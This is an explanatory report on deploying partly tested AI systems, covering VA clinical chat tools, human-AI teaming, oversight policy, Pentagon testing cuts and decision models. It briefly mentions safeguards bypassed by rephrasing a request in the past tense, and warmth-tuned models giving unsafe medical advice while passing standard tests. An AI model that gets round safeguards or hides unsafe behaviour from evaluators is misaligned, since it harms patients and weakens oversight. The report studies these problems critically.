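# Fielding partly tested AI systems in human teams: the decision, the conditions for safety, and the effects of early failure

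## What it means to field an AI system before testing is finished

Fielding an AI system means putting it into real work, where its output affects what people do. The term is military, but hospitals, transport operators and software companies face the same decision. They often make this decision when the system is only partly tested, meaning that some of the evidence needed about its intended use, working conditions or users is still missing. Fielding a system at this stage can be reckless or sensible, and people disagree about it partly because they use "untested" to describe several different situations.

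A recent case is the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. When its inspectors began a review in October 2025, the department was letting staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it had built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters patient details and an instruction, called a prompt, and receives text that she can copy into the medical record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal application. It classed 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes.

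Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as health and safety. VA did not classify its chat tools as high-impact, so these requirements did not apply. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors thought the comparison was flawed, and they seem right, because a chat tool composes a new account of the patient's visit rather than finding existing pages. VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. It classified the Scribe as high-impact, with the corresponding testing and monitoring, although most of the shared clinical prompts had the chat tools do a similar job.

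A clinician and a chat tool working on a note make up a small human-AI team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a report by the body that advises the US government on science, defines such a team as people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that designers can't deliver what the word "teammate" implies, and prefers "supertools". The committee keeps the word "team" because it describes interdependence, but denies that it implies the machine is anyone's equal. The clinician and the tool at VA are interdependent because the quality of the note depends on the prompt she writes and on whether she catches the errors in the output.

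### Three gaps in the evidence

VA had no error rate for its own tools because it did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the text they produced. The inspectors had to rely on figures from a study of a different system by Elham Asgari and colleagues. That study found a rate of 1.5 percent for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and rated 44 percent of these as major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. It also found that the system left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of these omissions were major. These figures are a reason to worry about VA GPT, but its own error rate still needs to be measured.

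Missing test records leave whoever must approve a system in much the same position as unfinished testing does. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers at the US tax agency told inspectors they had checked the data behind their AI systems, but four of five high-impact uses had no testing documentation.

Suppose VA had run Asgari's test on its own tools and got the same figures. Its managers would then have measured the weakness, and measuring it again would not help. They could improve the prompts, restrict the tools to notes where an omission does little harm, require a second reader, or decide that the rate was tolerable. Calling the tools "untested" would then be wrong, and it would hide the fact that someone has to decide what to do about the weakness.

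Testing is also unfinished, though this is easier to overlook, when a developer has measured a system thoroughly and got good results but has not tested it with the people who will use it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In controlled tests, the system was about as accurate as human specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it proved unusable because of conditions in and around the clinics that researchers discovered only by going there.

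Even when a tool is usable, its accuracy is a poor predictor of how well people will perform with it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. Using both is a success if the alternative is people alone, since accuracy rises by 14 points, but not if the alternative is the AI alone, which is 4 points more accurate. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports the same ordering in six clinical study settings, where clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone.

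A better model does not always fix this. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising a system's accuracy could lower the team's performance, because people struggled to predict what a more complex model would do. Kulveit and colleagues think testing the system alone is worthwhile but measures something different from testing it with people.

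### Kinds of test and levels of authority

Test engineers have long made a similar distinction between developmental and operational tests. A developmental test, run by or for the developer, determines whether the system does what it was designed to do. An operational test determines whether the system serves its purpose when the intended users work with it in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense (DoD) covers developmental tests of AI in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and operational tests of AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Realistic conditions can be broad. For the cybersecurity part of an operational test, *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and a representative environment, which may include the maintainers, the training and the help desk.

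For a hospital, any trials that Microsoft ran on Copilot Chat as a general product would count as developmental tests. An operational test would need clinicians, real notes and a normal working day. Developmental tests cannot replace operational ones because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) warns, technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operation.

How much evidence a system needs also depends on its authority. It may only advise, act after a person approves, or act alone. VA GPT only advises, because nothing it writes reaches the record unless a clinician copies it there. If it filed a note when the clinician clicked "approve", it would act after approval. If it filed notes overnight without review, it would act alone. One system can have different levels of authority for different functions, which is why the National Academies chapter raises the questions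 "from whom" and "to do what" about any autonomy. For example, a spacecraft may wait for orders about nearly everything but still shut itself down into a safe mode when it detects a fault.

An oversight policy specifies which outputs or actions a person must check, approve or take over. VA's leaders relied on the responsibility of the individual user. This is a loose form of policy, and a fragile one, because the formal division of authority can gradually stop matching what people do. For example, a clinician who pastes in forty drafts a day without reading them has, without anyone deciding it, let an advisory tool act alone.

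### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that the system will perform. It is an attitude, and researchers measure it by asking people, usually with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, which an observer can count. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A doctor may say in a survey that she distrusts the chat tool and still paste in its draft because the clinic is running an hour late. A manager who saw only the survey would wrongly conclude that staff were being careful.

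Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when a clinician signs a summary that leaves out an allergy. Under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right, as when a clinician dismisses a correct warning about two drugs because the last three warnings were false. Raising trust is a poor goal by itself because it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. The team needs people who can tell good outputs from bad ones. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* notes that in the experiments Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, people who were less accurate than the AI were also not very good at judging when to follow it.

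### Early fielding and premature fielding

VA could not have tested its tools exhaustively, however long it waited, because nobody can do this for a system that learns its behaviour from data. An engineer can read the rules in an ordinary program and work out how it will treat an untested input, but a learned system usually has no such rules to read. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A thousand good notes are therefore evidence about similar notes but do not guarantee that the next one will be good, and clinicians could ask for an unlimited variety of notes.

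A system can also fail on inputs very similar to ones it handles correctly. Bengio and colleagues mention safeguards that blocked a harmful request until someone rephrased it in the past tense. The National Academies give the example of a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light.

AI systems and the conditions they are used in also keep changing. Patients, equipment and habits change, so the cases in use come to differ from the cases in the tests, a problem known as distribution shift. The software changes too, and evidence about an old version may not apply to the new one. The National Academies committee considers the usual order of developmental and then operational tests reasonable for systems that behave the same way every time, but unsustainable for AI, because developers update the code constantly and a small change can have unexpected effects. At VA, for example, neither chat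 tool could search the web at the time of the review, but the health service has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

If complete testing is impossible, every learned system in use is only partly tested, so fielding one before testing is complete is not in itself grounds for criticism. An organisation fields a system early when some evidence is still missing, and prematurely when it lacks evidence or safeguards that the stakes require. Ambient AI Scribe looks early rather than premature, because VA was still piloting it under testing and monitoring rules. Based on the inspectors' evidence, the chat tools were premature, at least for writing clinical notes.

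In VA's defence, one of its leaders told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise needless bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House memorandum does direct agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, but the inspectors replied that it also requires precautions in proportion to the risk. The inspectors' own use of Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents suggests how to read that requirement. They held that this was not a high-impact use because AI was not the principal basis of their decisions. The same tool can therefore be acceptable in an inspector's office and premature in a clinic, so an organisation has to judge each use separately. People who accept the definition can still disagree about what a given use requires.

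### What the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society asks for

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has more than 3,000 members, including psychologists and engineers, who study how people work with technology. In its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (5 March 2026), it objects to the push for "untested, immature AI" in American defence, including the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. It urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications such as defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless the system meets six conditions. The first three are safeguards, and careful testing must establish the other three.

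1. The system supports human oversight by showing people what it is doing and intends to do, its current state and goals, how well it is performing, and how able it is to handle present and upcoming situations.
2. It remains ultimately accountable to human decision-makers and keeps within safety constraints.
3. It has protection against cyberattack, manipulation and outside interference.
4. It performs appropriately and accurately in the context of use.
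5. It can detect and correct emergent or unexpected behaviour.
6. It supports the people who work with it and monitor it, so that they can understand its decisions and detect and respond to its errors.

The society's conditions are more persuasive than its general claim that AI cannot yet perform reliably where lives are at stake. It supports that claim with works from 2021 and 2023, which are old for this field. But even a far more capable system would need to meet the conditions, and the fourth and sixth directly address the gap that made the eye-screening tool in Thailand fail. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society put the human side of the case more simply in an earlier policy statement, which said that people must know when to trust the output, understand the system's deficiencies and be able to override it.

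The list's weakness is that it contains no numbers. It doesn't specify, for example, how accurate a clinical note or a targeting system must be. On a strict reading, no system could be shown to meet the fifth condition, because nobody can write down unexpected behaviours in advance. The condition becomes feasible if it means that detection and correction must demonstrably work on the faults testers can find or provoke.

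A better objection from a manager in a hurry is that some faults appear only in use. The eye-screening case supports this objection as much as it supports the society's position. Bengio and colleagues describe another example, in which language models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The National Academies committee concedes that users will inevitably discover problems in operation, whatever testing comes first. If so, a rule against fielding a system until the evidence is in may prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires.

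The same committee nevertheless calls it "not ideal" to rely on users to find faults, particularly where safety is at stake, and wants tests with users before each software update. Some faults that occur in real use can also be found without exposing anyone to them, for instance in a silent trial, where the system runs on live cases and staff do not see its output. Such trials cannot reveal faults that arise when people react to the output, and the manager is right about those.

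But his argument works only if somebody can notice the faults. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools, and that those in charge of them had not coordinated with its patient safety centre. When the inspectors later searched the safety-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, they found no mention of AI. The tools may have caused no trouble, but it is at least as likely that trouble went undetected, since the form had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which records a chat tool had helped to write. VA has agreed to include AI in its safety monitoring, with a target date of April 2027.

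## Who decides to field early, and under what pressure

At the VA, the department that gave staff the chat tools also decided that the rules for high-impact AI did not apply to them. The arrangement is common. Whoever wants a system in use often also judges whether the evidence is good enough, while the harm from a wrong judgement falls on a patient, a customer or a soldier who had no part in it. Settings differ a good deal in whether anyone outside that circle has to agree. The usual position in the United States is roughly this:

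| Setting | Who signs off | Evidence the rules require | What the decision-maker can waive | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | A regulator, for medical devices; the hospital, for everything | Safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose, for devices only | Testing on the hospital's own patients | Patients, and clinicians who sign |
| Companies | A manager or executive | Usually none before use | Any internal rule | Customers, job applicants, staff |
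| AI laboratories | The company's leadership, advised by safety staff | Tests and safeguards under the company's own framework | Parts of the framework | Staff, and outsiders the model can reach |
| Armed forces | The service or agency running the project | Operational tests by law for major weapons; department policy for much other AI | Requirements that are not in statute | Service members and civilians |

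### Hospitals

An AI product may need two approvals before it reaches a patient, and people often confuse them. The first comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a manufacturer may sell software as a medical device for a stated purpose. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA does not judge whether the product will work with a particular hospital's patients, equipment and staffing. This kind of clearance would not have revealed the problems that made the eye-screening tool unusable in Thai clinics.

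Much hospital software needs no clearance. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted administrative software and some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. The second exemption makes sense only if clinicians have time for that review.

The second approval comes from the hospital itself, where a committee of clinicians, IT staff and lawyers can typically demand a local test, restrict the tool or refuse it. No general federal rule sets how accurate a tool must be on the hospital's own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, but only 44 percent had evaluated them locally for bias. Hospitals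 with high operating margins were more likely to do these checks. Hospitals short of money are therefore the most likely to skip them, even though local approval is the stage most likely to catch a failure like the Thai one.

Part of the pressure comes from suppliers. In the same survey, 79 percent of the hospitals with predictive models used ones from the company that supplied their electronic records. These models come as part of software the hospital already runs, so refusing one can take more effort than accepting it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that vendors also introduced AI to agencies that had set out no specific requirement for it (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). VA, the Department of Defense and two other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so one hospital may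 repeat another's mistake.

When a hospital wrongly decides to field a tool early, the patient is harmed first, and the clinician who signed the note may have to answer for it. VA's reliance on individual responsibility is hard on her, because she did not choose the tool and nobody could tell her its error rate.

### Companies

In most companies, a manager can field an AI system on her own authority or that of the executive above her. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers needs no licence and generally has no legal duty to measure its error rate first. Legislators and regulators have set stricter rules for some uses. California requires companies to get permits before they run driverless cars on public roads. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

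Even then, the required evidence can be narrow. The New York audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. It doesn't measure whether the tool selects suitable applicants, so a tool that picked at random would do very well on it.

Elsewhere, the main restraint is the prospect of paying for mistakes afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The award put the loss on the right party, but a company that saves millions on call centres can afford many such awards, and most customers with a claim that small will never bring one. Liability is a better restraint where a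 single error is expensive, as it is with cars.

Incentives inside the company also favor fielding a system early. A manager who launches can point to savings this quarter, but if she waits for a test that prevents a failure, nobody sees what was prevented. Her superiors wrote any internal rule that would make her wait, and they can suspend it.

### AI laboratories and their own staff

AI laboratories are companies too, but they field a new model twice. Their own staff use it first, to write code and run experiments, and the public gets it later. The companies largely write the rules for both releases themselves and revise them often.

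The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, must also have them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

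The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before an external launch once a model reaches a relevant capability threshold. A safety case is a documented argument that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use, but only for the thresholds on AI research and development. Both frameworks therefore treated release as the main point at which developers must show that a system is safe, and internal use as a special case.

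California law follows the same pattern, though it also covers internal use. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework that covers decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a model, they must publish a report on it. For internal use, they must send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, by default every three months. Outsiders can therefore examine the case for releasing a model but not for using it internally.

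The argument for the lighter treatment is convincing for a model that only advises. The first users are few and expert, they know the model is new, and the company can withdraw it in an afternoon. Their use also produces evidence that no earlier test could. The argument is much weaker for an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, because staff may give it access to company code and the internet. It can then harm people outside the company without ever being released. The agent's authority matters here, so one that acts alone inside a laboratory seems to need about as much evidence as one that acts alone for a customer.

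The laboratories also take competition into account. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must first confirm that the risks have changed and must publicly announce the adjustment. The exception is limited, but it is based on the idea that one developer's caution achieves less when another has gone ahead. The Pentagon now applies similar reasoning on a larger scale and with fewer conditions.

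### The Pentagon's orders for speed

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, in a memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to work with vendors so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

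Thirty days is enough time to repeat a set of standard checks but hardly enough to run an operational test, and the thirty days start again with the next model. The department would probably have to rely on whatever testing the laboratory did before release, which provides developmental evidence and mostly concerns other customers.

The deadline is also the same for every use. One of the seven projects Hegseth launched, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. Another, Agent Network, develops agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A month may be plenty of time to check a model that drafts travel requests but far too little to check one that helps choose targets.

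To support the deadline, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. He also told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress has required for major weapons, but it can apparently waive requirements in the department's own manuals on testing AI, except where they restate the law.

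This power is more worrying because the official who decides when speed can take priority over caution is also responsible for both. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the AI office both leads the adoption of AI and oversees its responsible use. In August 2025, the department moved that office under the same under secretary who now runs the board.

The department argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means roughly how well a system's behaviour fits what its users intend. Hegseth wants small, accountable teams to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, waiting is also dangerous, since soldiers may die for lack of a tool that a rival already has, and a year-long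 test protects nobody if the model is obsolete after six months. And if some faults appear only in use, as the National Academies committee concedes, early use is the quickest way to find them.

The critics' best reply to this serious argument does not dispute that there is a race. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI". He argued that troops need to know a system's limits to use it well. The department used to argue something similar. GAO notes that the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI presented trustworthiness as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

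Hegseth also asserts his comparison of risks for all uses at once, without giving an estimate for any of them. It may well be true of drafting and search software. In targeting, the risk of imperfect alignment includes killing the wrong people, and a rival's speed does not reduce that risk.

His argument also depends on the department learning from what it fields. He asked for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but not for an error rate. GAO found that the department was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Without such records, early fielding carries the risks of an experiment but may not produce the knowledge meant to justify them.

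In June the president imposed a general duty to test that ranks above the department's own rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump ordered national security agencies to take measures, including testing and evaluation, to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He also ordered them to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. According to the summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations.

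Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the memorandum an important step and noted its orders for standard test methods, an AI test range and an update to the directive on autonomous weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

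The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* offers the most useful criticism for anyone who has to approve a system. It argues that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. A board inside the department presumably can't waive a president's order, but the order is general. The detailed rules for testers are mostly the department's own, and the board may be able to waive those. The council wants Congress to put the main elements into law, which would protect them from the board and from the next president, who could otherwise rescind Trump's memorandum as Trump rescinded Joe Biden's.

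### The cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's central testing office now has fewer people to verify that systems work. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give an independent view of whether weapons work before troops depend on them. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its workforce. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order left it with 30.

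The office has since recovered a little. The posts listed by unit in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 in January 2026. The same table adds up to 89 for May 2025, not 126, probably because it omits directorates that the reorganisation abolished. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266.

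The reasons GAO gives for the removals, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), include completed testing, cancellations, mergers and decisions by the office that oversight was no longer necessary, so not all 92 programmes necessarily lost oversight they needed. The better evidence of harm comes from the staff who assess individual programmes. They told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They think the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

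Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished the office's deputy director posts and gave their duties to more junior staff. The deputies had ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, which helped when they had to tell a military service that its weapon did not work. The reorganisation closed a directorate that covered emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office.

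A programme can also avoid the office's oversight by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips many of the usual steps and falls outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. GAO reported that the office's staff worried the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational tests, but did not claim that any service had done so.

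Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth gave the broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He is willing to see more programmes fail or waste money if troops get useful equipment sooner.

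This trade is coherent, but cutting the testers is an odd way to make it. The department can field a weapon with a documented weakness and tell the crew to work around it, but if nobody has documented the weakness, the crew finds out in combat and bears the risk that Hegseth meant to put on the acquisition system.

Members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees complained in a letter of 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, and that by 31 July it had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. They also cited GAO's December 2025 review of the department's testing policies. According to GAO, the department had agreed at least in part with 12 of the review's 13 recommendations, but the members said it had not yet addressed any of them.

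GAO identified a risk, and its report covers weapons in general rather than AI. None of this evidence shows that a defective weapon has reached troops because of the cuts, but a smaller test office makes it harder to find out whether one has.

### The survey of ten AI projects

GAO's October report is about AI specifically. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. The uses included recognising targets automatically and supporting tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest counts:

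- Six of the ten offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

Any system used in battle carries risks, so the six offices that had identified some were doing their job. The four that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked for risks. The three "don't know" answers are also a bad sign, because monitoring after deployment makes early fielding defensible, and someone has to plan and pay for that monitoring beforehand.

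GAO's survey shows that oversight was already patchy before the January memorandum ordered the department to speed up. GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth signed the memorandum, so critics cannot use it to show the memorandum's effects. GAO also warned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department.

Few people could have repaired it. By February 2026, the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties.

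The principles have little force, and an office did not need a waiver to ignore them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

Members of both parties have raised concerns about this. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican congressman Don Bacon said that the department has enough people in charge but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

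The department has since continued to look for faster approvals. On 27 October, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider whether one security authorisation could serve several parts of the military. That would save repeated paperwork and may be sensible for security alone, but it would be a mistake to let a shared authorisation replace an operational test of each use.

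On 13 November, the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that existing programmes will continue and that, under Marine Corps guidance, the rules on responsible use stay the same. Outsiders may now find this harder to check. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the renamed office to give the public the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

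## Weighing early fielding against waiting

The Pentagon argues that waiting can do more harm than fielding an imperfect system. This is sometimes true, and a rough calculation helps to tell when. Besides fielding or waiting, an organisation can test a system first, or field it and withdraw it if it proves bad.

In an invented example, a hospital team sorts 10,000 referrals a year and gets 5 percent of them wrong. With an AI system, the team would get 4 percent wrong if the system is good for this work and 8 percent wrong if it is bad. The manager puts the probability that it is good at 0.7. For each option, she can calculate the expected number of errors in the first year by averaging the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

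- If she never fields the system, the team makes 500 errors.
- If she fields it now and keeps it, the team makes 400 errors with a good system and 800 with a bad one. The expected number is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 800 = 520.
- If she tests first, with a three-month silent trial, the team makes 125 errors on the 2,500 referrals that arrive in the meantime. Over the other nine months it makes 300 errors if she fields a good system and 375 if she rejects a bad one. The expected number is 125 + 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 375 = 447.5.
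- If she fields it now but withdraws a bad system after three months, the team makes 400 errors with a good system. With a bad one it makes 200 before the withdrawal and 375 after it. The expected number is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 575 = 452.5.

The order changes if she has reason to be more confident:

| Option | Expected errors if the probability of a good system is 0.7 | Expected errors if it is 0.95 |
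|---|---|---|
| Never field | 500 | 500 |
| Field now and keep | 520 | 420 |
| Test first | 447.5 | 428.75 |
| Field now, withdraw if bad | 452.5 | 408.75 |

A good system removes 100 errors a year and a bad one adds 300, so fielding a system permanently reduces expected errors only if the manager's probability that it is good is above 0.75. At 0.7, fielding it permanently is worse than never fielding it, even though it is probably good.

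Testing first and reversible fielding differ only in the first three months. If the system is good, a trial allows 25 errors that the system would have prevented in that time. If it is bad, the trial avoids 75 extra errors. At a 0.7 probability that the system is good, the trial allows an expected 17.5 errors and avoids 22.5, so testing is slightly better. At 0.95, it allows 23.75 and avoids only 3.75, so fielding is better. The better choice again changes at 0.75, so the manager only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that.

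### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that use reveals a bad system as fast as a trial does. In a silent trial, the manager can check the system's answers against the team's own. Once staff see the output, she loses that independent check, and an error they accept looks like a correct decision. If she took six months to notice a bad system, reversible fielding at 0.7 would give 475 expected errors and do much worse than testing.

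The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the 8 percent occurs because tired staff accept whatever the system suggests. A silent trial would not detect this, so the manager would field the bad system after three months and keep it. Testing first would then give 515 expected errors, which is worse than doing nothing.

The figures also hold only if a failure leaves no lasting damage and the team returns to 5 percent errors on the day the system is withdrawn. But staff may be out of practice or may distrust the next system. At a 0.95 probability of success, reversible fielding is expected to produce 20 fewer errors than testing. The system fails with a probability of 0.05, so a failure would have to do damage equal to 400 errors to cancel that advantage. At 0.8, damage equal to 25 errors would be enough.

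The remaining assumptions are easier to check: the trial costs nothing, the error rates stay constant, every error is equally bad, and only the first year counts. Counting only the first year favours early fielding. At 0.95, fielding the system and keeping it whatever happens gives fewer expected errors than testing over one year, but more over two years (840 against 833.75), because a bad system continues to do harm in the second year.

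### Whether use or time reveals the harm

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI because they make different assumptions about learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a planner who can discover harm only by adopting the technology. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods and, with probability *µ*, a larger harm *d*. If the planner can reverse adoption, it is worthwhile when *b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b* > 0, where *δ* is the weight she gives to the second period. The last term is the value of continuing if no harm has appeared, and it can justify adoption even when she expects a loss in the first period.

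The same thing happens in the hospital if no trial would be informative. If the probability that the system is good is only 0.5, the manager should expect 150 errors in the first three months of fielding instead of the usual 125. But if she can withdraw a bad system after that, she should expect 487.5 errors over the year, which is still fewer than the 500 expected if she never fields it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They say they make this assumption mostly for simplicity. They also assume that some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt slowly and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely. Gans agrees that irreversible adoption is a reason for caution, but finds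 that some early adoption can still be best.

Neither model shows which kind of learning a hospital faces, but the hospital can often work this out by asking which of the faults it fears would show up in tests on past cases or in a silent trial.

In both models, a period without observed harm also counts as evidence of safety. This is reasonable only if somebody is looking for harm, and VA had no formal way to do that.

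Expecting AI to improve quickly can strengthen the case for waiting or running a pilot instead of deploying fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three options in a theoretical model. Gaurav Tewari, of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, argues that a company that builds today's AI deeply into its work may capture only a small part of later improvements without paying for the integration again. The argument is weaker if the company can swap in a new model cheaply. Tewari also leaves out competition, which is the Pentagon's main reason for hurrying.

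### RAND's case for early automated cars

The strongest quantitative case for early fielding concerns cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing automated cars on American roads once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the main results. In the short term, the 10 percent policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they explored. In the long term, it saved more in all of them, in many cases by over half a million lives.

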